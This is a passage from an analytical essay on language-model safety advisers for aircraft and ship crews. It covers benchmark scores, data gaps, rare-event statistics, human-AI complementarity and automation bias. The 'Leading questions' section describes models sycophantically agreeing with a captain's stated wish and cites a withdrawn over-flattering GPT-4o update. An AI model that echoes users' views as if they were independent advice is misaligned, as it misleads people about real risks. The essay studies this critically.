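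There is less evidence on estimating risk. Siddique cites work by Collier and colleagues in which language models were adequate at thinking up product hazards but struggled with numerical risk assessment. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each assessed risk alone. All these results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are at least one generation old.

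### Tests of newer models

Models from 2026 know a good deal about aviation. In the *Pre-Flight* results of 29 June 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 82.7% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 79%. The best score in early 2025 was about 75%. Brooker and Hughes put expert performance at around 95%, but that figure comes from a small quiz of volunteers at an aviation conference. Developers have released stronger models since June.

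The scores probably understate what such models could do as advisers. The models answered without access to manuals, and a few questions referred to diagrams they did not receive. Some of the official answers were also wrong. Brooker and Hughes corrected two after noticing that nearly all the models chose a different answer that fitted the regulations better, and they marked others for review. The models did worst on US regulations, with an average error rate of 53%. An adviser that could look up the regulation should do better, but this would need testing, because retrieving documents often made the older models in *LabSafety Bench* perform worse.

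A knowledge test still doesn't cover most of what an adviser needs to answer a question about risk. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. At airports without a control tower, pilots announce their positions on a shared radio frequency and keep apart by listening to one another. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios for one such airport in California, based on real types of incident and reviewed by pilots. Six models read the radio transcript and weather report for 94 of these scenarios and classified each as normal or dangerous.

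The table gives each model's results with its best prompt. The last column applies those results to a setting where 1 situation in 200 is dangerous.

| Model | Dangerous scenarios caught (of 63) | False alarms (of 31 normal scenarios) | True warnings if 1 in 200 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 10 | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 62 | 2 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61 | 2 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 57 | 0 | Uncertain |
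| Gemma-2-9B | 57 | 0 | Uncertain |
| Mistral-7B | 54 | 0 | Uncertain |

Two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous, so even GPT-5.4's warnings were right 86% of the time. Where danger is rare, nearly all of them would be false. The models with no false alarms are not necessarily better, because the test had only 31 normal scenarios. A model with an actual false-alarm rate of 9% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in all 31. If GPT-4o had that rate, only about 5% of its warnings would be true where danger is rare.

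GPT-5.4 raised false alarms partly because its threshold for answering "danger" was low. The instructions told the models to give that answer for any conflict or communication gap. GPT-5.4's scores imply that, without worked examples, it raised false alarms on 21 of the 31 normal scenarios. Three worked examples cut this to 11, and an instruction to reason step by step cut it to 10. The model still ranked the scenarios well. A randomly chosen dangerous scenario had a 95% chance of receiving a higher danger score than a randomly chosen normal one. Developers could therefore reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before the model issues a warning, but it would then miss some dangers.

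This ranking does not measure calibration, because it would stay the same if a model halved every probability. The test also used written scenarios from a single airport, and Darrell and colleagues designed the system to review flights afterwards, not to advise pilots in the air.

Combinations of hazards may be a particular weakness. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 20 scenarios in which several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. In one, carbon monoxide stood at 80% of its limit, carbon dioxide at 82%, fine particles at 80% and volatile organic compounds at 81%. Workplace safety standards have a formula that adds the fractions for substances with similar effects on the body:

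0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23

A total above 1 is cause for concern. The models generally checked the readings one by one and declared the air safe, although they were almost perfect at spotting a single reading above its limit. DeepSeek scored highest for recommending the right action, at 0.59 out of 1, and two of the others scored zero.

The result is suggestive at most. The four pollutants do not obviously have similar effects, so the formula may not apply to them. The marking is also doubtful, because the models scored poorly on comparing readings with limits in the same scenarios where Iqbal reports that they correctly found every reading within range. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer the strongest. Even so, the problem is easy to fix, because ordinary software can add the fractions and give the total to the model, which then only has to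 explain it.

### Missing and false data

An adviser can reason well and still give bad advice because it knows only what it gets from sensors or the crew. Live readings can correct a crew's mistaken belief, as they might have at Three Mile Island, but they can also be wrong or missing.

Most large ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which other crews use to see the traffic around them. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that a company that sells maritime tracking analyzed about 102,000 vessels and found 266,119 gaps in these broadcasts between January and May 2026, including 33,045 that lasted more than a week. The company also counted about 280,000 cases of false broadcasts, most of them from ships that transmitted a fixed false position.

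Suppose a ship's officer asks the adviser whether it is safe to cross a channel. An adviser that relied on AIS alone would miss any ship that isn't broadcasting and could take the water there to be open. Radar could detect the ship, so the adviser should compare the two sources and report any disagreement. If it has no second source, it should say that it can detect only ships that are broadcasting.

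The crew's account is incomplete in a different way, because people report what they consider relevant, and that depends on what they think is happening. A doctor who believes a patient has a chest infection may describe the cough and leave out a recent long flight, which would have pointed to a blood clot. The adviser can sometimes recover the missing fact by asking a question before it answers. Too many questions would delay its advice in an emergency, so it should ask only when the reply could change that advice.

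Developers can test how well a system handles situations where some facts are hidden from it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) has models carry out aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and checks all their actions against safety rules from the aircraft's handbook. Some of the rules depend on hidden conditions. An adviser would need a similar test that includes cases where the right answer is "I don't have enough information to judge."

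Designers can also make the adviser narrow its answers as its data become outdated or incomplete. With current weather, fuel and runway reports, it could rank the airports and give probabilities. If the runway report passed a set age, it could list the hazards but withhold the ranking. If it lost the aircraft's position or fuel data, it could only quote the manuals. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, since a language model might overlook an old timestamp and answer as fluently as before.

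The limits would sometimes keep the adviser from answering when the crew most wanted help. At Palo Verde, for instance, an adviser that depended on the alarm system would have lost its data when the crew lost its alarms. The adviser should therefore have a separate connection to the most important instruments, and the crew should always be able to see which inputs the adviser has lost.

### Leading questions

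The wording of a question can also distort the answer. A tired captain who wants to land may ask, "We can continue, can't we?" Language models tend to agree with the views that users express, which researchers call sycophancy. This is partly because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

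Merely repeating the captain's view is especially harmful in an adviser because the crew may mistake it for an independent opinion. The crew then feels surer of the plan but has learned nothing about the risk.

Most benchmarks miss this problem because their questions are neutral. Diemert and Weber worded all 78 of their questions the same way, asking whether a given action could lead to a given danger. A benchmark for advisers should describe the same situation but vary the question, such as "Is it safe to continue?", "Should we divert?" and "We can continue, can't we?", to test whether the wording changes the advice.

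Software could reduce the effect by rewriting the crew's question in a neutral form before passing it to the model. For example, it could turn the captain's question into a request to compare continuing with diverting and list the main hazards of each. It must keep any factual claims in the question. "We can continue, can't we, now that the wind has dropped?" contains an opinion to remove and a claim about the wind to keep and check.

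Repeated questions create a similar risk, because a habitual risk-taker can keep asking until the adviser approves. Suppose an adviser wrongly approves a dangerous plan 10% of the time, and each rewording gives it an independent chance to err. The chance of at least one approval in five attempts is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real answers to similar questions would not be independent, so the figure would probably be lower. The adviser could counter this by showing its earlier answers and explaining which new fact, if any, changed its advice.

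### Rare events

The most dangerous events also have the fewest records. If aircraft have made 3,000 landings on a runway in similar conditions without an overrun, the risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. This follows from the statistical rule of thumb that, after *n* trials without an event, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*. If a combination such as a wet runway, a strong crosswind and a brake fault has occurred only 30 times, all without an overrun, the limit is about 1 in 10. Both figures are risks that the records cannot rule out, not estimates of the actual risk.

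Siddique argues that good risk judgement comes from years of comparing predictions with outcomes, and that giving a model more documents may not give it that judgement. But people rarely get this feedback on rare events either. Most airline pilots, for example, will never experience a runway overrun. An adviser could draw on decades of records from many airlines, which no individual could do, but only if the owners of those records share them. Siddique notes that organisations often keep incident data private because of liability and commercial concerns.

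Near misses provide more data than accidents. An airline can record how much runway remained each time an aircraft stopped, and a landing that used all but 100 metres is informative even though nothing went wrong. Developers can combine these records with a braking model to estimate how often an aircraft would need more runway than it had. The estimate depends on assumptions about the most extreme cases, which have the fewest landings to check it against. Simulated accidents can add examples, but only of the kinds someone has thought to simulate. Darrell and colleagues built their scenarios from 12 categories, so their results provide little evidence about dangers outside those categories.

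Records also reflect crews' caution. Pilots who doubt that they can land in a strong crosswind usually go elsewhere, so the landings on record come disproportionately from crews who had reason to be confident. An adviser that learned from those landings alone would underestimate the risk for crews in doubt, who are the most likely to ask. To correct for this, developers would need data on the crews who turned away, including what they knew when they decided. Without such data, the adviser should tell the crew that the past landings may not be comparable and should not give a precise probability.

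## When a crew with an adviser catches more than either alone

Suppose a crew finds 80 of every 100 hazards on its own and an adviser finds 70. If the adviser is as likely to find a hazard that the crew missed as any other, it finds 14 of the crew's 20 misses. Only 6 escape both:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The crew and adviser together would find 94%, more than either would alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Radpour uses this calculation to object to a 70% pass mark for laboratory assistants, and projects the benefit for three cases.

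| Case | People find | AI finds | Both miss | Gain over people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 8% | 12 points |
| Rested, average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% | 14 points |
| Tired, on a night shift | 50% | 70% | 15% | 35 points |

These figures are calculated from assumed detection rates, not measured. Radpour expects the crew and the adviser to miss mostly different hazards, reasoning that fatigue, tunnel vision and habit cause people to overlook hazards but don't affect a language model.

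The calculation assumes that the crew's and the adviser's misses are independent, that the crew acts on every correct warning, and that the crew searches as carefully as it would without an adviser. It also assumes that the AI examines everything, as Radpour's assistant does by auditing the work continuously. For a safety oracle, any hazard the crew does not ask about counts as one the adviser missed.

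### Shared misses

The crew and the adviser have correlated errors if they tend to miss the same hazards. For example, the adviser might still find 70 in 100 hazards overall but miss 60% of those that the crew misses.

| | Adviser finds | Adviser misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew finds | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Crew misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Now 12 hazards escape both, twice as many as before, although the adviser's own score is still 70%.

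Researchers have measured this overlap on a large scale in breast screening. In Norway, two radiologists independently read each mammogram. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on past images in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025). Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 1,812 within two years of an examination that had found none. If all 1,812 count as misses, the radiologists missed 23% of the cancers. The AI missed 20% when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of examinations.

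If the radiologists and the AI had missed cancers independently, about 4.6% of the cancers would have been missed by both. The actual figure was 14.4%. The AI missed 7% of the cancers that the radiologists found and 62% of those that they missed.

Some of these cancers were probably impossible to see at the time. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reexamined the images from 46 cancers that had appeared between screenings and judged that 19 of the examinations (41%) had shown no sign of cancer. A more capable reader could not have found those cancers, although a different kind of scan might have shown them. Similarly, if neither the crew nor the adviser has any information about ice on a runway, a better model won't help, but a new sensor might.

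The errors of language models and doctors overlap less. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five models, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians left the right diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases. The models omitted it in 34% to 54% of all cases and in 49% to 69% of the cases physicians missed. The errors were therefore correlated, but even the least helpful model listed the right diagnosis in 31% of the cases physicians missed. When software combined one physician's list with one model's, the result was more accurate than either list.

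The same data suggest that an adviser adds less to a good team than to an individual. When software pooled the lists of five physicians, the right diagnosis was missing in only 22% of cases, and the models supplied it in 17% to 32% of those cases. A real crew talks instead of pooling lists, so it may not do as well as the five physicians, but its members will have caught some of one another's errors before they consult an adviser.

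A second AI would be a less independent check than a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested online workers and AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three workers voting on each answer got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet were wrong on the same 22% of questions, compared with an expected 13% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and models, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors.

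Designers can't rely on telling a model to think differently from the crew. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models make correlated errors in forecasting. The researchers told models to correct likely human errors, to argue against the human view or to use different information, but none of these instructions reliably removed the correlation.

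Shared evidence can also make a crew too confident. Suppose two pilots think there is a 1 in 5 chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a runway is dangerously slippery. They then receive a reassuring braking report, which is four times as likely if the runway is safe as if it is slippery. The odds of danger fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. The adviser has read the same report and also reassures them. If the pilots count the adviser's reassurance as new evidence, they lower the odds again to 1 to 64, or about 1.5%, although they have learned nothing more about the runway.

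Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and work out when it does more harm than the advice does good. In their model, people benefit from even a weak AI if its information overlaps little with their own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The overlap depends mainly on which sources the AI can use and changes little as the AI becomes more capable. To reduce it, designers would need to give the adviser data that the crew lacks.

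### Warnings that the crew rejects

A correct warning helps only if the crew acts on it. In the earlier example with independent misses, the adviser finds 14 of the 20 hazards the crew missed. If the crew acts on half of those warnings, it avoids 7 hazards and the other 13 still get through.

The Norwegian data show that experts can look into a genuine warning and still dismiss it. The 1% of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious included 147 of the cancers that screening had missed. At least one radiologist had already marked 51 of them for discussion. Doctors had called back 21 of the 51 women for more tests, which found no cancer. An AI flag on those 51 examinations would have added little to what the radiologists had already considered.

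Advice can also lead people to abandon a correct judgement. If the crew and the adviser miss hazards independently, the adviser fails to flag 24 of the 80 hazards that the crew finds. If the crew dismisses a quarter of those 24 because the adviser did not mention them, the total missed rises from 6 to 12.

Shi and colleagues found signs of this effect. In one version of their study, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet had got wrong alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Their accuracy at recognising unsafe detailed plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%, while they got better at recognising safe ones. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. The participants were not experts in the subjects they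 judged.

### A crew that searches less carefully

The crew may also look less hard because it has an adviser to fall back on. Suppose its own detection rate falls from 80% to 60%. If the adviser misses 30% of hazards, independently of the crew, then 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of hazards escape both, which is still better than the 20% the crew originally missed alone. But if the adviser misses 60% of what the crew misses, 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% escape both, and the crew would be safer without the adviser.

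The cases fit one formula:

share missed = *m* × (1 − *a* × (1 − *s*))

Here *m* is the share of hazards that the crew misses when it has an adviser, *s* is the share of those that the adviser also misses, and *a* is the share of correct warnings that the crew heeds. The formula leaves out false alarms and correct findings that the crew abandons.

| Assumptions | Crew misses (*m*) | Adviser also misses (*s*) | Warnings heeded (*a*) | Hazards missed |
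|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 20% | – | – | 20% |
| All three premises hold | 20% | 30% | 100% | 6% |
| Correlated errors | 20% | 60% | 100% | 12% |
| Half the warnings heeded | 20% | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| Less effort | 40% | 30% | 100% | 12% |
| Less effort, correlated errors | 40% | 60% | 100% | 24% |
| All three problems | 40% | 60% | 50% | 32% |

The crew can relax much less if it and the adviser tend to miss the same hazards. If their misses were independent and the crew heeded every warning, the crew's own detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the adviser did net harm. With the correlated errors in the table, it could fall only to 67%.

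The tired crew in Radpour's example has the most to gain from an adviser because it misses half the hazards. Even if the adviser also missed 60% of those hazards, the share missed would fall from 50% to 30%. But a tired crew may also ask fewer questions and check the answers less carefully, and Radpour's calculation of a 35-point gain leaves out both effects.

### The "competence shadow"

Siddique offers a more detailed theory of how AI assistance could weaken people's own search for hazards. It concerns engineers who analyse a system's safety during its design. They know some things that the AI does not, such as how similar equipment has failed in use, but its output draws their attention away from those areas. Siddique calls this narrowing the "competence shadow" and proposes four mechanisms:

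- **Scope framing.** The AI's list suggests which kinds of hazard count, so engineers find it harder to think of other kinds. In Siddique's example, an AI lists mechanical failures and collisions for a care robot and omits the ways that a confused resident might behave around it.
- **Attention allocation.** Engineers spend their time checking what the AI found, because this is easier and gives visible results, and have less left to look for what it missed.
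- **Confidence asymmetry.** Engineers readily keep a hazard that the AI also found but doubt one that it did not mention.
- **Time compression.** Managers see the AI produce a draft in minutes and shorten the time allowed for the whole analysis.

Each mechanism multiplies the ability that remains after the others. Siddique assumes that framing leaves 80% of possible hazards within reach, that 30% of the effort still goes into independent search, that engineers keep 70% of the findings that the AI lacks, and that they have 60% of the original time:

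0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone therefore finds only about 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65%, together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, which is much less than the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique compares this arrangement, in which the AI goes first, with three others.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
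| Serial dependency | The AI drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead engineer merges their findings | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | Engineers look for the hazards; the AI formats documents and checks references to standards | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | An engineer finishes an analysis, then asks the AI what is missing | 90% |

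The 88% for independent analysis involves three engineers and the 68% involves only one, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Siddique's formula gives 73% for three reviewers in the serial arrangement, which is still 15 points below the 88%. The AI adds little to the 88%, since the same formula gives 87.8% for the three engineers without it.

Siddique also derives a condition for the serial arrangement to do no harm. If *h* is the share of hazards that an engineer finds alone and *r* is the share of that ability left after all four mechanisms, the AI must find at least:

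*h* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* × *h*)

With *h* = 0.85 and *r* = 0.10, the AI must find about 84% of hazards for the arrangement to break even, nearly as many as the unaided engineer finds. Siddique gives the threshold as 74%, an arithmetical error. If the AI finds only 65%, the engineer must keep about two-thirds of their normal ability to break even.

Tool augmentation does little harm if the AI does only clerical work. Siddique assumes a 3% chance that the AI ends up doing some of the safety reasoning, which would affect half the hazards. The expected loss is then 1.5% of what the engineers would have found.

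The logic of the joint-miss formula also applies to human-initiated exploration. The engineer misses 15% of hazards. The AI could find 65% of those, but the engineer's analysis narrows its search, so it finds 45.5%. The engineer accepts 70% of the AI's suggestions, which adds nearly 5 percentage points to the engineer's own detection rate of 85%. This calculation holds only if the engineer works as thoroughly as before. If the prospect of help lowered the engineer's own detection rate to 78%, the gain would disappear.

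The formulas follow from Siddique's definitions, but the numbers in them are illustrative assumptions, and Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The multiplication is also part of the definition, so it is not evidence that the mechanisms compound in this way. The 30% for attention matters most, and it may be too pessimistic. It implies that an engineer with 30% of the search time finds 30% as many hazards, but people often find the obvious ones first. Siddique cites some evidence that assistance can do harm. In an experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI help reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

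The theory applies to crews only by analogy, but it suggests that the order of steps in a consultation matters. When pilots discuss the dangers themselves and then ask the adviser what they have overlooked, the process is close to human-initiated exploration. It is closer to serial dependency if they start by asking the adviser for the dangers and work from its list.

### What experiments show on average

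The main baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 370 effects measured in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The researchers expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary, to compare different tasks.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the people or the AI alone by 0.23. On decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than the better one alone by 0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing text, they did better by 0.19, but there were too few of these tasks to rule out no effect.

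When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The review mostly covered older kinds of AI, and results may have been improving by the end of its period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall loss or gain from combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two alone.

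In newer studies, people working with AI still do worse on average than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. As of 26 October 2026, their results covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most did not test the AI alone. Without 8 outliers, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

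Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. An airline could try having the adviser calculate fuel and landing distances while the crew judges whether the controller's information makes sense. This is only a correlation, though, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

These averages are not enough to decide whether a crew should have a safety oracle. Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, speed or quality, not whether people missed a rare danger. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the first review, argues that experiments have given people too little chance to learn how to work with an AI. A crew that used the same adviser for months could learn where it tends to be wrong, at least on common problems.

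### When the adviser is the better judge

If the adviser is better than the crew at a task, letting the crew overrule it can make decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. In one, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. In the other, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

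Doctors can lose accuracy in the same way. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This result is not universal, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone.

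A crew can catch many of an adviser's errors and still get fewer decisions right than the adviser would alone. Suppose the adviser is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the crew overrules it 15 times. If the crew corrects 5 of the adviser's 10 errors but reverses 10 correct answers, only 85 decisions are right. The crew improves the results only if it is right in more than half of the cases where it overrules the adviser.

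Software is not necessarily better at choosing whether to trust the person or the model. Shi and colleagues tried to pick the better answer in each case based on how confident each was. A perfect chooser would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than always using the person or the model, whichever was more accurate.

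In aviation, crews must already obey the collision-avoidance system's resolution advisories, because the system is the better judge in that task. Amin and colleagues expect the range of such tasks to grow. In their model, if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the AI alone eventually makes the best decisions, however much its information overlaps with theirs. For a task at that point, a safety oracle whose advice the crew is free to reject would be the wrong design.

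The main reply is that average accuracy hides the cases where the crew is most useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions involve unusual circumstances.

| | Errors in 980 ordinary cases | Errors in 20 unusual cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser decides | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Crew decides | 98 | 4 | 102 |
| Adviser decides ordinary cases, crew decides unusual ones | 29 | 4 | 33 |

The adviser makes far fewer errors overall than the crew. But if an error in an unusual case does at least nine times as much harm as an ordinary one, the crew is safer. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even where AI is more accurate on average. The arrangement in the last row is better still, but it requires the crew to recognise which cases are unusual.

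People do not automatically judge better than an AI just because a case is unusual. *Confirmation bias* cites experiments by Liu and colleagues (2021) on three tasks, with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. People working with the AI still did no better than the AI alone, even though it was much weaker than current models.

Crews have a stronger case for overruling the adviser when they have information it lacks. Pilots who smell smoke before any sensor detects it have good reason to reject advice to continue. They should also tell the adviser about the smoke and ask again, because it may be able to identify the nearby airport with the best fire service.

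## Overreliance and underreliance

A crew over-relies on an adviser when it follows wrong advice or skips a check because it has an adviser. It under-relies when it rejects correct advice or never seeks advice that would have been correct. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms of overreliance, errors of commission and errors of omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine did not alert them to it.

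Suppose the adviser tells the diverting pilots that the nearest runway is dry, although the tower has just reported standing water. If they believe the adviser and land, they make an error of commission. If they instead ask the adviser about hazards, and it lists only the crosswind, they make an error of omission by assuming the list is complete and never asking the tower about water. Errors of omission are a particular risk with a safety oracle because it warns only when asked.

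### Bias, complacency and reasonable trust

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. Another common explanation is complacency, in which operators assume that all is well and stop looking.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that researchers are too quick to blame complacency. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. It helped some readers with some cases but increased other readers' errors, and this could happen even when readers said they distrusted it. One possible reason is that more sensitive software also marks more harmless spots. Readers spend time working out why each spot was marked and have less time for the rest of the image, so they can miss a cancer even if they don't trust the software. Another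 is that a reader who would normally recall a patient over a borderline spot may become less cautious when the software has not marked it.

Relying on an imperfect adviser can also be sensible. Alberdi and colleagues cite an argument by Wickens and Dixon that busy operators knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to free their attention for other tasks. If the adviser is right 95% of the time and a check would use five of the crew's last ten minutes of spare fuel, skipping the check may be the best choice. An investigator who studies only the flight that went wrong may judge that choice to be overreliance.

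No one can tell from the outcome alone whether a crew erred. Suppose the adviser correctly estimates a 2% chance of an overrun at one airport and 5% at the only other one within reach. The crew chooses the first and runs off the end of the runway. The advice was good and the crew was right to follow it, because the other airport was riskier. The decision would be harder to defend if the crew had ignored contrary evidence or had not made a ten-second call to the tower that would have changed their choice.

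### Switching and holding

Advice can correct or spoil a decision only when it differs from what the crew would have done without it. Researchers therefore ask people to answer alone, then show them the advice and let them answer again. They measure two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%. The switching rate is how often people adopt correct advice after first answering incorrectly. The holding rate is how often they keep a correct answer after seeing incorrect advice.

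Suppose a crew makes 1,000 decisions with an adviser. In 40 of them, the crew is wrong at first and the advice is right. In another 20, the crew is right at first and the advice is wrong.

| | Cases | Crew follows the advice | Crew keeps its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew wrong, advice right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Crew right, advice wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The switching rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the holding rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The crew gains 30 right decisions and loses 12, so it makes 18 more right decisions than it would have made alone.

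Whether this is an improvement depends on what the errors cost. The 30 rescued decisions outnumber the 12 spoiled ones by 2.5 to 1:

30 / 12 = 2.5

The adviser therefore does net harm once a spoiled decision does more than 2.5 times the harm that a rescued one prevents. This could easily happen if most rescues spare passengers a needless diversion while most spoiled decisions send an aircraft to an unsafe runway. If the crew kept to its own judgment in 14 of the 20 cases, only 6 decisions would be spoiled and the threshold would rise to 5 times.

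The sum of the two rates also shows whether the crew can tell good advice from bad. A crew that switched at random in 75% of disagreements would have a holding rate of 25%, so the two rates would add up to 100%. In the example they add up to 115%, so the crew has some ability to spot wrong advice, but not much.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The switching rate was 64.3% and the holding rate was 64.6%, which add up to 129%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, 17 of them after wrong advice.

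These physicians got more answers wrong through underreliance than through overreliance, despite the paper's title. They stuck to a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right one. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five points more often than the physicians who had its help. If they had always followed it, they would have corrected another 61 wrong answers and changed another 25 right answers to wrong ones. That would have been worthwhile unless changing a right answer to a wrong one does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents.

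### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began in flight simulators in the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term in *Automation Bias* as errors of omission and commission that people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information carefully. They studied pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials.

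Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indications of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

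The pilots evidently knew the right rule but did not apply it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so their memories were not a reliable guide to what they had done either. An airline that asks its crews whether they check the adviser's answers should therefore treat the replies with caution.

The experimenters also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The experimenters found this only when they looked back through the data, and these pilots may have been more careful in other ways.

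To measure how an automated aid affects vigilance, Skitka gave 80 students a simple computer task in which they tracked a target, watched four gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half of them worked without an aid. The other half had one that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

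| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People usually cite this experiment for its error rates. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. They still did better overall, giving about 11 more correct responses where the aid worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. The aid was therefore helpful only if the two kinds of event mattered roughly equally.

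Students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it, although the gauges were on the same screen. Exaggerated faith in the machine therefore does not explain their errors, and telling a crew that its adviser is fallible is unlikely to be enough to prevent similar ones.

The participants were students doing a repetitive task, and the aid gave instructions without being asked. A pilot who asks an adviser a question is already paying some attention to the problem, so the rates may not apply to consultation.

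### The Ohio State experiment

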